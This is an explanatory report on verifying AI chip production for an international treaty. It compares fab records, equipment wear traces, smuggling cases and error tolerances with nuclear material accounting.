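| Customs entries | Exporter, importer and customs office | Shipments across borders | Only if the description is accurate |

Few published figures show how long companies keep these records. Semiconductor Engineering's *Too Much Fab And Test Data, Low Utilization* reported in 2021 that military and car companies' contracts required chipmakers to archive data for 10 to 15 years. *The Importance of Long-Term Data Archiving in The Semiconductor Test Industry*, a page by yieldWerx, which sells archiving software, says that data on products replaced every year has less need of long-term storage. AI chips also change quickly, so fabs may have little commercial reason to keep their full records for a decade.

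Fabs are more likely to keep records that take up little storage. At GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, the test results for a single wafer could already take up 15 or 16 gigabytes in 2021. A list of 100 million chip IDs would take up only 10 gigabytes, even at a generous 100 bytes each. A fab that deleted its machine logs and detailed test results to save money could still afford to keep every ID.

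### Checking one record against another

Take an invented AI chip with two processor dies and eight memory stacks, whose true production figures are

1,025 wafers started − 25 broken or scrapped = 1,000 wafers finished

1,000 wafers × 60 dies = 60,000 dies

60,000 dies × 70% yield = 42,000 working dies

42,000 dies ÷ 2 = 21,000 packages

21,000 packages × 8 = 168,000 memory stacks

21,000 packages × 95% passing the final test = 19,950 finished chips

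Suppose the manufacturer wants to hide a tenth of the finished chips, or 1,995. Making them took 100 finished wafers (four full lots), 4,200 working dies, 2,100 packages and 16,800 memory stacks. The manufacturer could falsify the records at several points, but each false entry would leave a mismatch somewhere else.

| False entry | What no longer balances |
|---|---|
| Delete four lots from the lot histories | The lithography logs show 6,000 extra exposures for every layer, if each exposure prints one die. The packaging plant has received 4,200 dies from wafers that do not exist. |
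| Report a yield of 63 percent instead of 70 | The test results for individual dies still show 42,000 that work. The packaging plant has used 16,800 more memory stacks than the reported dies need. |
| Report that 85.5 percent of packages passed the final test instead of 95 | The plant should have 3,045 failed packages but can show only 1,050. |
| Record the four lots as phone chips | Nobody has received the phone chips, and 16,800 memory stacks have no matching processors. |

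The false yield would be the hardest of these for outsiders to notice, because 63 percent is plausible for a large processor. To hide the false test result, the manufacturer could claim that the missing chips had failed and already been destroyed. That is a good reason for the rule in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that broken chips count as working until someone certifies their destruction.

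Real accounts would also have to include unfinished wafers and unused memory, so inspectors would need to know the stocks of both at the start and end of the period, as nuclear accountants do. They would need accurate details of each chip's design too. IAPS notes that two of the three main versions of NVIDIA's H100 ship with five of their six memory stacks enabled. An inspector who assumed five per chip when the factory had used six would underestimate memory use by a sixth, which is more than the discrepancy in the example.

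A company that controlled all these records could falsify them so that they agree. TSMC, for example, both fabricates and packages the H100, so its wafer and packaging records are not independent. But other companies make the memory, and buyers have their own records of what they paid for. To hide the 1,995 chips, TSMC would need outside help or a believable explanation for the extra memory.

### Are these records harder to fake than a reactor's?

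A forger would have to make all of a fab's records agree, as at JEEP II, the Norwegian research reactor, but a fab has far more records than the reactor. In the engineer's example, the machines produce 250,000 streams of readings, and the timestamps in those readings have to match the movements of hundreds or thousands of lots.

But a fab's records are digital, so inspectors could not date them by examining ink or dents in the paper. A forger would need to falsify only the records that still exist, and a fab could believably claim that it had deleted old machine data because storage was expensive. Some gaps would exist even if nobody had tried to hide anything. An engineer at Texas Instruments told Semiconductor Engineering that the industry often could not trace where its data came from, and the publication found that different companies and departments kept their data in incompatible systems.

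The main advantage of chip records over reactor records is that many companies hold parts of them. One government usually held all of a military reactor's accounts, with rare exceptions such as Britain's plutonium exchange with the United States. Almost every AI chip involves similar exchanges between the fab, the memory maker, the designer and the buyer, often across borders.

### When the order book names the wrong customer

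A fab can accurately record how many chips it made and still be wrong about what they were or who they were for. TSMC made nearly 3 million chips matching a design ordered by the Chinese company Sophgo, and they probably ended up with Huawei, according to the South China Morning Post's *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine*. US trade restrictions bar Huawei from receiving goods made with American technology. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number of chips obtained through front companies at more than 2 million. The two figures may not cover the same chips.

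TSMC's lot histories presumably included all these wafers, but an inspector searching the order book for Huawei would not have found them. An inspector who trusted the customer's description of the product might also have left them out of the AI chip count. In November 2026 the US government tried to address this problem with a new export rule. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) reports that under the rule, fabs can no longer rely on the customer's specifications to judge how powerful a design is.

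Taking chips apart can correct the written records. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the research firm TechInsights opened several of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors and concluded that TSMC had made the dies. TechInsights also found parts from the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix. These findings show where the parts came from but not how many Huawei received.

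Customs entries are easier to falsify than production records, because a smuggler only has to deceive the officials who see the shipment. Cankaya cites a network that American authorities shut down in December 2025. It had used shell companies and false shipping documents to export, or try to export, at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips to China. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 to 6,400 chips. The fab would have counted them correctly, because they were ordinary products that smugglers diverted after the sale.

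### Fixing the record before anyone disputes it

Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (which also produced the draft treaty), worries that someone could alter TSMC's records to hide diverted chips. In August 2025 Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, for allegedly stealing manufacturing secrets. Insiders who can photograph secret documents might also be able to alter production records.

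Cankaya therefore wants TSMC to publish a cryptographic commitment to its list of chip IDs. Like the hash of the JEEP II file, this short string of characters would no longer match the list if anyone changed an entry. It would not reveal what is on the list.

The method uses a Merkle tree, which is built from hashes. Suppose the list has only four IDs:

1. TSMC calculates a hash of each ID, which gives four hashes.
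2. It joins the first two hashes and calculates a hash of the result, then does the same with the other two. That leaves two hashes.
3. It joins those two and calculates one final hash, called the root, and publishes it.

Changing the third ID would change its hash, then the hash of the second pair, and then the root. Anyone who had saved the published root would see that the new one didn't match it. Deleting an ID would also change the root.

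TSMC could also prove that one ID was on the list without showing the others. For the third ID, it would reveal the hash of the fourth ID and the hash of the first pair, so that anyone with the third ID could recalculate the root. The number of hashes needed grows very slowly with the length of the list, so proving that one ID is on a list of a million takes only 20. Web browsers already use the same structure to check public logs of website security certificates, which by Cankaya's count hold more than 2.5 billion entries.

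TSMC would publish a new root whenever it added a batch of chips, but not the size of the batch, so the public would not learn how many chips it had made. To get a count, inspectors would need to see the full list, recalculate the root to check that nobody had changed the list, and work out which IDs belonged to AI chips. They would also have to allow for chips that contain more than one die and for dies that never became finished chips. In the invented example, 42,000 working dies became 19,950 chips.

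Cankaya's title overstates the evidence. The article cites no statement from TSMC that it has such an archive. Cankaya infers that it does because the industry standard for chip IDs dates from 2013 and fabs need to trace manufacturing problems. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the archive is complete or that TSMC has kept the IDs of chips it made several years ago.

Like the JEEP II hash, a commitment proves only that nobody has changed the record since TSMC published the root, not that the record was accurate to begin with. If TSMC left 4,200 dies off the list before calculating the root, the incomplete list would still match it.

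Cankaya considers this kind of fraud far-fetched, because someone would have had to make unregistered chips before governments had much reason to want them, and pressure TSMC into cooperating without any outsider or whistleblower noticing. This argument is good for chips made years ago but weaker for future batches, because a government that expects a treaty has an obvious reason to keep some chips off the list. The commitment would also cover only TSMC, so it would provide no information about chips from Chinese fabs.

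Inspectors could test the list by reading the IDs of chips in ordinary use. If a tenth of the chips on the market were missing from it, a random sample of 30 would have a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one of them. If only 1 percent were missing, inspectors would need to sample about 300 chips for similar confidence. But if the missing chips had all gone straight to a secret data centre, no sample from other sites would include them.

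Owners would struggle to defeat such a test by changing the IDs. They could damage an ID by blowing more fuses, but to change it into another valid one, they would have to open the package and rebuild the circuit with an ion beam. Laboratories can look for signs that a chip has been opened and resealed. Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers, by contrast, would not withstand a determined adversary.

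SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, has published advice that goes further than a single commitment. It describes cryptographic links between successive manufacturing steps, which would make changes anywhere in a chip's history detectable.

### What inspectors would do in a fab

Most recent proposals focus on counting chips as fabs make them. Scher and Thiergart propose installing cameras in fabs and sending inspectors to check capacity, audit inventories and interview employees. They rate this as highly feasible and think it could begin within a year. Companies would also document every transfer and period of storage to give each chip a chain of custody. Scher and Thiergart give tracking raw materials and machine parts only a medium rating and estimate that it would take one to three years to prepare, partly because it is unclear whether the materials are specific enough to AI chips.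 They describe all these ratings as rough estimates.

The *International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have inspectors monitor the fabrication of processors and memory, then testing, packaging and assembly. Any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. According to the draft's notes, monitoring existing production is "quite feasible" because few plants are involved. Most AI chips come from versions of one TSMC process that probably only two or three plants can run, and two or three companies dominate the memory market. The notes describe China's own supply chain as a partial exception.

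The notes also acknowledge that it is hard to tell what a chip does by looking at it. For now, inspectors could recognise AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, but designs will change. As a precedent, the notes cite a 1987 US-Soviet treaty on medium-range missiles, which let inspectors weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a missile when they left a missile factory. Chips would need much closer checks, because thousands fit in a small van.

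*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a stricter control for a plant making special security processors. Machines could be locked to one approved design, and a representative of an international body would have to authorise each machine before it made anything else. A similar lock could stop an AI chip fab from recording AI chips as phone chips, but it would be much harder to introduce where the same machines regularly switch between many customers' products.

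Fabs would probably resist sharing their records, because yields and customer orders are valuable secrets. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) proposes neutral outside verifiers and ways of sharing data that protect such information. The paper is mainly about tampering with chips, but its conclusion that no single technique is enough also applies to counting them. The same caution applies to the global monitoring network proposed by AMC Insights (2026), which would use chip export data along with information from power grids and cloud services. Export data alone would have missed Huawei's purchases through Sophgo.

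To count chips that a fab made before cameras and machine locks were installed, inspectors would have to rely on the surviving records, the chips they could find, and the people who worked there. Baker and colleagues treat interviews as a separate layer of verification, because inconsistent answers can reveal a violation. Someone who ran the packaging line, for example, might remember a product that does not appear in the records.

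## Does chipmaking equipment keep a physical trace of its output?

Some chipmaking equipment keeps a physical trace of its use, but no known trace is as good as the one in a reactor's graphite. The closest match is in the glass lenses of older lithography machines, which slowly become denser as laser light passes through them. At best, this change could show roughly how much a machine had printed, not how many of the chips were AI chips. Photomasks and scrapped chips can show which kind of chip a fab made, but they are poor evidence of how many it made.

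Reactor graphite works as a record of plutonium production because its isotope changes accumulate, operators can't easily reset them or replace the graphite, and known physics connects them to the amount of plutonium produced. Chipmaking rearranges atoms without changing their nuclei, so inspectors would have to look at ordinary wear, deposits and waste. Engineers have measured some of this wear carefully, but to make parts last longer rather than to count wafers. None of the studies below is a blind test like the one at Trawsfynydd.

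### Lenses that become denser

Older lithography machines shine a 193-nanometre ultraviolet laser through lenses made mostly of fused silica, a very pure glass. The light compacts the glass, and a change of a few parts per million can spoil the image. Liberman, Rothschild and colleagues write in *Testing of Optical Materials for 193-nm Applications* (1998) that the lens should ideally last as long as the machine, generally about ten years. The compaction therefore accumulates in a part that fabs rarely replace.

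Morton, Sandstrom and Partlo, in *Long life fused silica ultraviolet optical elements*, a patent from the laser maker Cymer, give a formula for the compaction:

C = 0.145 × (N × I² / t)^0.52

C is the resulting change in the glass's refractive index, in parts per million. N is the number of laser pulses in millions, I is the energy of each pulse in millijoules per square centimetre, and t is its length in nanoseconds. With the patent's example values of 0.1 millijoules and 30 nanoseconds, 100 billion pulses would give

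C = 0.145 × (100,000 × 0.1² / 30)^0.52 ≈ 0.9 parts per million

Inspectors would use the formula in reverse, calculating the number of pulses from the compaction. Because the exponent is about a half, this roughly doubles the percentage error, so a 5 percent error in the compaction becomes an error of nearly 10 percent in the number of pulses. Inspectors would also need to know the pulse energy. If they assumed a value 10 percent too low, they would overestimate the number of pulses by 23 percent.

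Differences between pieces of glass matter far more. Liberman and colleagues compared more than 20 samples and found that compaction after the equivalent of ten years' use varied almost tenfold. A tenfold difference in compaction corresponds to an 80-fold difference in pulses by Morton's formula. But the samples' curves all had the same general form, so inspectors could calibrate the method if the manufacturer had kept a piece of the same glass. Liberman and colleagues wanted more data on whether pieces from one batch behave alike.

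Some grades of glass expand instead. *Lifetime Modeling of Laser-Induced Density and Refractive Index Changes in Fused Silica* (Moll, 2003) shows that the optical distortion can start in one direction and later reverse. A lens with zero measured distortion could therefore be new or well used. Moll separated the underlying effects by combining two kinds of optical measurement, and inspectors might be able to do the same.

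Erasing the compaction is possible but probably impractical. Morton and colleagues report that it does not reverse at room temperature, even after ten years. Heating a test sample at 750°C for an hour removed it completely, but would probably ruin a finished lens. Their patent also describes compacting the glass before shaping it, so inspectors would need to know the glass's original condition.

### Mirrors in newer machines

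The most advanced chips require machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Glass absorbs this light, so the machines use mirrors. *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography* (Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) explains that a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, and a large collector mirror gathers the light the tin gives off. Some of the tin lands on the mirror and dims it.

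Fomenkov (2019), in *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM*, reports that the mirror in three successive models lost reflectivity at 0.6, 0.4 and 0.15 percent per billion pulses. By 2021 the loss was down to 10 percent after 200 billion pulses, or 0.05 percent per billion, according to a summary of a company talk by Chen, in *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*. A mirror that had lost 10 percent could therefore have received about 17 billion pulses at the oldest rate or 200 billion at the newest. Inspectors would know the model, but the loss also depends on how well hydrogen inside the machine cleans tin off the mirror.

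The mirror also records only a short period of production. Fabs replace it after 200 billion pulses, which take 46 days at 50,000 pulses a second. Specialists can then refurbish the old mirror. optiX fab (2013), a mirror-coating company, found damage only in the top part of the coating, so a new coating would probably remove the evidence.

A supplier's count of replacement mirrors might be more useful. If a fab replaced each mirror after a 10 percent loss, a machine firing for three-quarters of the year would need about six replacements that year. But a commenter on Chen's summary points out that operators can keep using a dim mirror by running the machine more slowly.

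Even an exact pulse count would not give the number of wafers, because the energy per pulse differs between light sources. A 250-watt source firing 50,000 times a second produces 5 millijoules of EUV light per pulse. According to Bits&Chips' *ASML hits 1000 W in EUV source proof of concept*, the strongest current source produces 600 watts from 60,000 droplets a second, or 10 millijoules per pulse, so it needs half as many pulses for the same amount of light. Running hours would not give the number either, because some machines expose more wafers per hour than others. According to heise's *EUV Lithography*, machines planned for 2030 should expose 330 wafers an hour, 50 percent more than a recent model.

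The mirrors that project the pattern onto the wafer stay in place longer, but manufacturers try to prevent them from changing. EUV light can compact the glass beneath their reflective coating. *Method for producing a reflecting optical element of a projection exposure apparatus* (Kaes, Bezold and colleagues, 2021) describes shielding the glass, or compacting it with electrons in advance until further radiation has little effect. It also notes that the compaction partly reverses over time.

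Carbon can also build up on these mirrors, from traces of hydrocarbons in the vacuum. *EUV optics lifetime* (van Kampen, 2016) explains that under strong light, the carbon's growth rate depends on the amount of contamination and not on the light. The thickness of the carbon would then be a poor measure of the number of exposures, just as the deposits at Pierrelatte depended on how much air had leaked in. Manufacturers also add hydrogen, which removes the carbon while the machine runs.

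### Deposits, worn parts and chemical waste

A light source that releases 50,000 tin droplets a second, each 27 micrometres across, uses about 0.3 kilograms of tin a day. The droplets flow constantly, and a catcher collects what is left, so tin consumption measures how long the source ran, not how many wafers the machine exposed.

Worn parts have the same limitation. Fomenkov reports that the device that produces the droplets ran for more than 700 hours on average, or about a month. At 125 wafers an hour, that is enough time for 87,500 exposures, but only if the machine never stops to wait for wafers. Vacuum pumps also wear while a machine is idle, and an overhaul removes the worn parts.

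Elsewhere in the fab, machines repeatedly deposit films on wafers and etch them away. Some of this material builds up on the chamber walls, and the thickness of the buildup could in principle indicate how much a machine had processed. But flakes from the walls can ruin wafers, so fabs clean the chambers regularly, and the buildup reflects only the processing since the last cleaning.

Chemical waste, such as used polishing slurry, solvents and acids, leaves the fab. Disposal companies' invoices may survive, but the amount of waste per wafer depends on the chip's design and the fab's recipes, and recycling would reduce it. These judgements about pumps, chamber films and waste are based on how the equipment works, not on measured rates.

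### Wafers are not AI chips

Counting wafers, like weighing uranium tails, gives only a total for all products. Even a perfect count would not show how many wafers were used for AI chips. The four largest American designers of AI chips used only an estimated tenth of TSMC's advanced wafers in 2025, so a 5 percent error in the total would equal half of their share.

Wear on lithography machines would also depend on the chip design, because a wafer goes through them once or more for each layer. If one design needs 20 EUV exposures per wafer and another needs 10, the same wear could represent twice as many wafers of the second design.

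Packaging plants may be a better place to look. The same designers used most of TSMC's advanced packaging, so a 5 percent error in the plants' total output would be only about 6 percent of the designers' share. But someone would first have to find a part of the packaging equipment that wears predictably and stays in place.

### How far photomasks can help

Photomasks are the main exception, because each one carries the pattern for one layer of one design. A surviving set could prove that a fab had been equipped to make a particular chip. In the Sophgo case, inspectors could have matched TSMC's masks to dies from Huawei's processors, whatever name was on the order, but they would have needed access to some of the industry's most closely guarded secrets.

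Masks are much less useful for counting. Haze gradually forms on masks used with 193-nanometre light, and fabs have to clean it off. Entegris, which sells equipment to prevent haze, and the Taiwanese chipmaker Inotera aimed for an initial mask life of 20,000 wafers. At the rates in the earlier invented example, that many wafers would produce 420,000 AI chips.

Suppose inspectors knew that a fab cleaned every mask after 20,000 wafers and that it had cleaned a particular mask twice. They still would not know how many wafers that mask had printed since its second cleaning, so their estimate could be off by up to 420,000 chips. Real fabs also clean masks when an inspection finds a problem, which makes the number of cleanings even less informative.

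Cleaning leaves physical marks on masks. Chen's *Mask Contamination* reports that Micron found pattern changes in some EUV masks after one cleaning, and that Samsung found a standard acid mixture could affect masks after as few as ten cleanings. Both companies were studying whether the masks still printed properly. Nobody in this work tried to infer the number of cleanings from the damage.

Other changes to masks give no more precise a count of past wafers. Fomenkov gives a rate of about one new particle per 10,000 wafers on an EUV mask. After 50,000 wafers, the expected number is five, but the actual number would typically differ by about two by chance, and cleaning removes the particles. Some masks also have a thin protective film, called a pellicle, whose transparency changed by no more than about 0.6 percent in tests of up to 10,000 wafers.

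A fab can also own several copies of a mask and discard the worn ones. Inspectors who examined only the surviving copies could at best estimate the fab's minimum output.

### Scrap and test wafers

Failed dies are chipmaking's closest equivalent to uranium tails, and they also show which product the fab was making. In the invented example, 60,000 dies with a yield of 70 percent leave 18,000 failures. If inspectors found all of them but knew only that between 25 and 35 percent of dies had failed, they would estimate total production at 51,000 to 72,000 dies.

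The method requires the fab to have kept all its scrap, which it has little commercial reason to do. If the fab had thrown away or hidden half of the failed dies, the estimate would fall by half. Test wafers and samples kept for quality checks could show that a fab had made a particular design, but a few samples would look the same whether it had made a thousand wafers or a million.

### Electricity, water and gas

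Utility companies keep their own records, so a fab could not change them alone. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring to verify that a fab has shut down. Verifying a shutdown is much easier than estimating how much a working fab has produced.

A fab uses a lot of electricity to keep its air clean and its equipment ready, even when it is processing few wafers. Suppose a fab uses 60 megawatts when idle and 100 at full production. Only 40 megawatts depend on output, so an unexplained 5 megawatts would correspond to an eighth of full production. Even an exact measurement of electricity use would not show whether the fab had switched from phone chips to AI chips. Water and gas use are weak evidence for the same reasons, and a fab that starts recycling water will buy less of it without making fewer chips.

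Utility records could still support inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections, including of fabs, as currently deployable, but notes that they are labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. Between visits, an electricity meter could show that a supposedly closed fab was running.

### How the candidates compare

In this table, "measured" means that engineers have published data on the change itself. The last column gives the implications for counting, based on those data or on how the equipment works. None of the work described here tested these traces against a fab's known output.

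| Trace | What it would count | How long it lasts | What engineers have measured | What is only inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction of silica lenses | Laser pulses, weighted by their strength | About ten years | Compaction curves for individual samples | Errors roughly double when converted to pulses |
| Dimming of EUV collector mirrors | Pulses since the last replacement | Weeks to months | Reflectivity loss per billion pulses | Number of wafers |
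| Changes in EUV projection mirrors | Little that relates to output | Carbon: until hydrogen removes it | Carbon growth and removal | No usable total |
| Tin use and worn source parts | Running time | About a month per part | Droplet size and rate; average life of parts | About 0.3 kg of tin a day |
| Chamber films and pump wear | Processing or running time | Until cleaning or overhaul | No rates used here | Too short a period to give a lifetime total |
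| Chemical waste | Processing of all products | Until disposal | No rates used here | Invoices might give a rough check |
| Photomask damage | Cleanings, for one design | Until the fab discards the mask | Damage from cleaning | Errors of hundreds of thousands of chips |
| Failed dies | Failures, for one design | Until disposal | No rates used here | Total production, if inspectors know the yield |
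| Electricity, water and gas | Activity of the whole fab | As long as suppliers keep records | No rates used here | Can reveal a secret restart, but not the product |

The lens would be the easiest of these to test properly. When a fab retires an old lithography machine, researchers could measure the glass and estimate the number of pulses before the owner reveals the machine's own count. Even if the estimate were accurate, they would still need the fab's records to learn which chips the machine had printed.

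## Where does the comparison between fissile material and AI chips fail?

In several ways, AI chips are easier to account for than fissile material. They are separate items, commercial firms make and own most of them, and most of the world's AI computing power is less than two years old. But chipmaking leaves little physical evidence, and better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a violator would need. A 1 percent error in the world total would already amount to enough chips to train one of the largest models of 2025 in about six weeks.

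| Difference | Fissile material | AI chips | Easier to account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Metal, powder and liquid, some of it lost in pipes and waste | Separate items that can carry identifiers | Chips |
| Signs of a stock in storage | Radiation | Nothing distinctive | Fissile material |
| Producers | Mostly secret state plants | Mostly commercial firms with customers and auditors | Chips |
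| Age of the stock | Mostly decades | Mostly under two years | Chips, while output keeps growing |
| Physical record of production | Graphite, tails and reprocessing waste | Weak or short-lived traces | Fissile material |
| What a violator needs | Kilograms, which can wait in a vault | From about a hundred chips to hundreds of thousands, running for months | Chips, if the treaty limits only very large training runs |
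| Effect of better know-how | Limited savings of material | Large and continuing savings of computing power | Fissile material |

### Separate items with commercial owners

A plant can lose kilograms of plutonium in its own ducts, as Rocky Flats did. Chips don't get lost that way, so a gap in chip accounts has fewer innocent explanations. The main one is that a company threw away old chips years ago and has no proof that it did.

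Chips can still go missing between one country's records and another's. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion gap, which would be about 80,000 chips if the servers cost an assumed $40,000 per chip. By contrast, the British and American figures for their plutonium exchange agreed after rounding. Chips are easy to count, but that did not help here because nobody was comparing the Chinese and Malaysian records at the time.

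Identifiers would make such comparisons much easier. They would also help with the random checks of listed chips that Baker proposes. For those checks, each site would have to keep its chips for a minimum period after they arrived, because otherwise an operator could claim to have just shipped a missing chip.

Baker points out that plutonium and uranium are rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. This helps inspectors search for unlisted stocks, whereas a crate of unpowered AI chips looks much like a crate of other electronics.

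Ownership also makes chips easier to count than fissile material. Commercial companies keep separate records of them, and Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Inspectors could check most of the world's stock by examining those five companies' purchases. The other 29 percent was nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, more than three times what OpenAI was using. It included the chips of Chinese companies, which outsiders know least about.

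Commercial ownership also complicates inspections. When governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. According to Baker, the nuclear-weapon states eased this fear by volunteering their own commercial plants for inspection. An agreement on chips might similarly have to treat American and Chinese firms equally, even if governments were much more suspicious of one group.

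### What growth does to old errors

Old mistakes matter less when output grows quickly. Suppose the computing power of new chips rises 2.5-fold every year, the rate that Epoch AI has measured since 2024. If the latest year's output is 1, the previous year's was 0.4, the one before that 0.16, and so on. The total is

1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67

The last two years account for 1.4 of this, or 84 percent. If inspectors' estimate of everything older were off by 20 percent, their total would be off by only about 3 percent (0.2 × 16 percent).

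Actual production has been even more concentrated in recent years, because output grew faster in 2023. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or 8 percent of the roughly 20 million sold by the end of 2025. These estimates leave out chips sold before 2022 and some designers' early products. Even if the true figure were twice as high, it would be only about 15 percent of the total.

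The United States followed the opposite pattern with plutonium, making most of it before 1970, when instruments and records were at their worst. Only about 5 percent of the weapon-grade plutonium was made after 1984, so a 20 percent error in the estimate of earlier production would equal 19 percent of the total.

Growth does not reduce errors about recent chips. The main outside estimate for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips was wrong by 15 percent. If inspectors were wrong by as much about chips from the last two years, their error would be about 13 percent of the total. They would do best to concentrate on the newest records, which are also the most likely to have survived.

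The advantage shrinks if growth slows. All but the last row of this table assume that output has grown at a constant rate for many years.

| Annual growth in output | Share of computing power made more than two years ago (percent) | Effect of a 20 percent error about that share (percent of the total) |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold, as in 2023 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 2.5-fold | 16 | 3 |
| 2-fold | 25 | 5 |
| 1.5-fold | 44 | 9 |
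| 1.2-fold | 69 | 14 |
| None, after ten years of constant output | 80 | 16 |

Growth in spending on AI chips and data centres could plausibly slow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts this spending at close to $1 trillion a year and says rapid growth is not guaranteed to continue after 2026.

A treaty could also end the growth. Suppose that governments start monitoring all new chips, but their count of existing chips is off by 10 percent. If output keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the error falls to 1.6 percent of the total after two years. If output stays at its latest level, the error falls to 4.5 percent. If the treaty stops production, the error remains 10 percent. So the more a treaty restricts chip production, the more accurate the initial count would need to be.

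### Old chips still work

Plutonium-239 loses only about 0.14 percent of its atoms in 50 years. Chips lose importance much faster, mainly because companies buy so many newer and better ones. In early 2022, the A100 accounted for all the NVIDIA computing power in Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. By the end of 2023, it and its Chinese-market version made up less than 2 percent of new sales. The Blackwell generation largely displaced the H100 and H200 in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

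An old chip keeps its speed until it fails. Epoch AI thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service, although people disagree about how long chips last. Suppose a government hides 1 percent of the world's computing power, and that total grows 2.5-fold a year. After two years the hidden chips are only 0.16 percent of the total, but they can still carry out the same training run.

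How much the aging of chips matters depends on the treaty's purpose. If the treaty is meant to stop a country from overtaking its rivals, the country's old chips become less of a threat as newer ones outperform them. But if it forbids training runs above a fixed size, old chips could still be used for a forbidden run. Baker suggests that governments might store discarded chips until they are obsolete, so that inspectors need not confirm their destruction. That would work better for the first kind of treaty.

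### How much error is tolerable?

One percent of a nuclear superpower's plutonium or HEU is enough for hundreds of warheads. The same share of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025 is about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 at the end of 2023 and about 400,000 a year later.

This can be converted into training runs. Epoch AI gives the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, so assume that the chips reach a third of it:

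200,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 1/3 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations per second

Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Epoch AI. The 200,000 chips could do that many operations in about 44 days, or in 73 days if they reached only a fifth of their peak speed.

The computation used in training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, so a comparable run in 2026 might take 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations. The world's stock of AI chips has also grown, to roughly 32 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026. One percent of that stock could finish the 2026 run in about four and a half months.

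An error in one country's total can matter just as much. About 10 percent of the world's AI computing power is in China, so a 10 percent error in China's total would also be about 1 percent of the world total.

The next table converts the size of the training run into the number of chips that a violator would have to hide, assuming the chips run for six months at a third of their peak speed.

| Training run | Operations | H100s needed | Share of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 (percent) |
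|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit in the draft treaty | 10²⁴ | about 100 | 0.0005 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | about 48,000 | 0.24 |
| Five times Grok 4 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | about 240,000 | 1.2 |

The first row shows the limit proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. No count of world production could be accurate to within 100 chips, so inspectors would need other ways to find small clusters. The draft agreement would ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would take about three years to reach the limit.

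Nuclear accounts can also miss small amounts. The 4 kilograms of plutonium in a typical warhead are 0.004 percent of what American production reactors made, so nobody could expect the national balance to reveal one hidden weapon.

A large hidden stock of chips is harder to use without being detected than a hidden stock of plutonium. Eight kilograms of plutonium metal would take up less than half a litre and could sit in a vault until someone needed it. The 48,000 H100s would draw about 72 megawatts for six months, at 1,500 watts each, which would give inspectors time to detect the power use. But Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips at separate sites could share one large training run. Ten such sites would be enough here, and each would draw only 7.5 megawatts.

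### Better algorithms

The figures in the table also depend on current algorithms. According to the draft treaty, improvements in algorithms and data are quickly making models trained with a given amount of computation more capable. If the computation needed halved every year because of better algorithms, training a model as capable as Grok 4 would take 12,000 hidden chips after two years instead of 48,000. The tolerable error would fall from 0.24 percent to 0.06 percent, or further if the world's chip stock also grew.

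Bomb designers have also learned to use less plutonium, but even a 4-kilogram design needs half of the 8 kilograms the IAEA allows for a first bomb. The draft treaty tries to deal with algorithms that need fewer chips by restricting research on AI algorithms as well as chips. Counting chips cannot show whether anyone is obeying the research restrictions.

Even without better algorithms, the size of the stock depends on what the chips are used for. Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for the usual measure based on 8-bit operations. Chips more than a year old provide about 22 percent of the total by the first measure and about 38 percent by the second. Old chips would therefore matter less under a treaty that limited the use of AI agents than under one that limited training.

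### Does the nuclear record support optimism?

Baker concluded in 2023 that nuclear inspectors had already managed most of the problems that well-prepared AI inspectors would face. The evidence came from treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, American and Russian limits on missiles, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest verification system for each kind of agreement had no known major failures.

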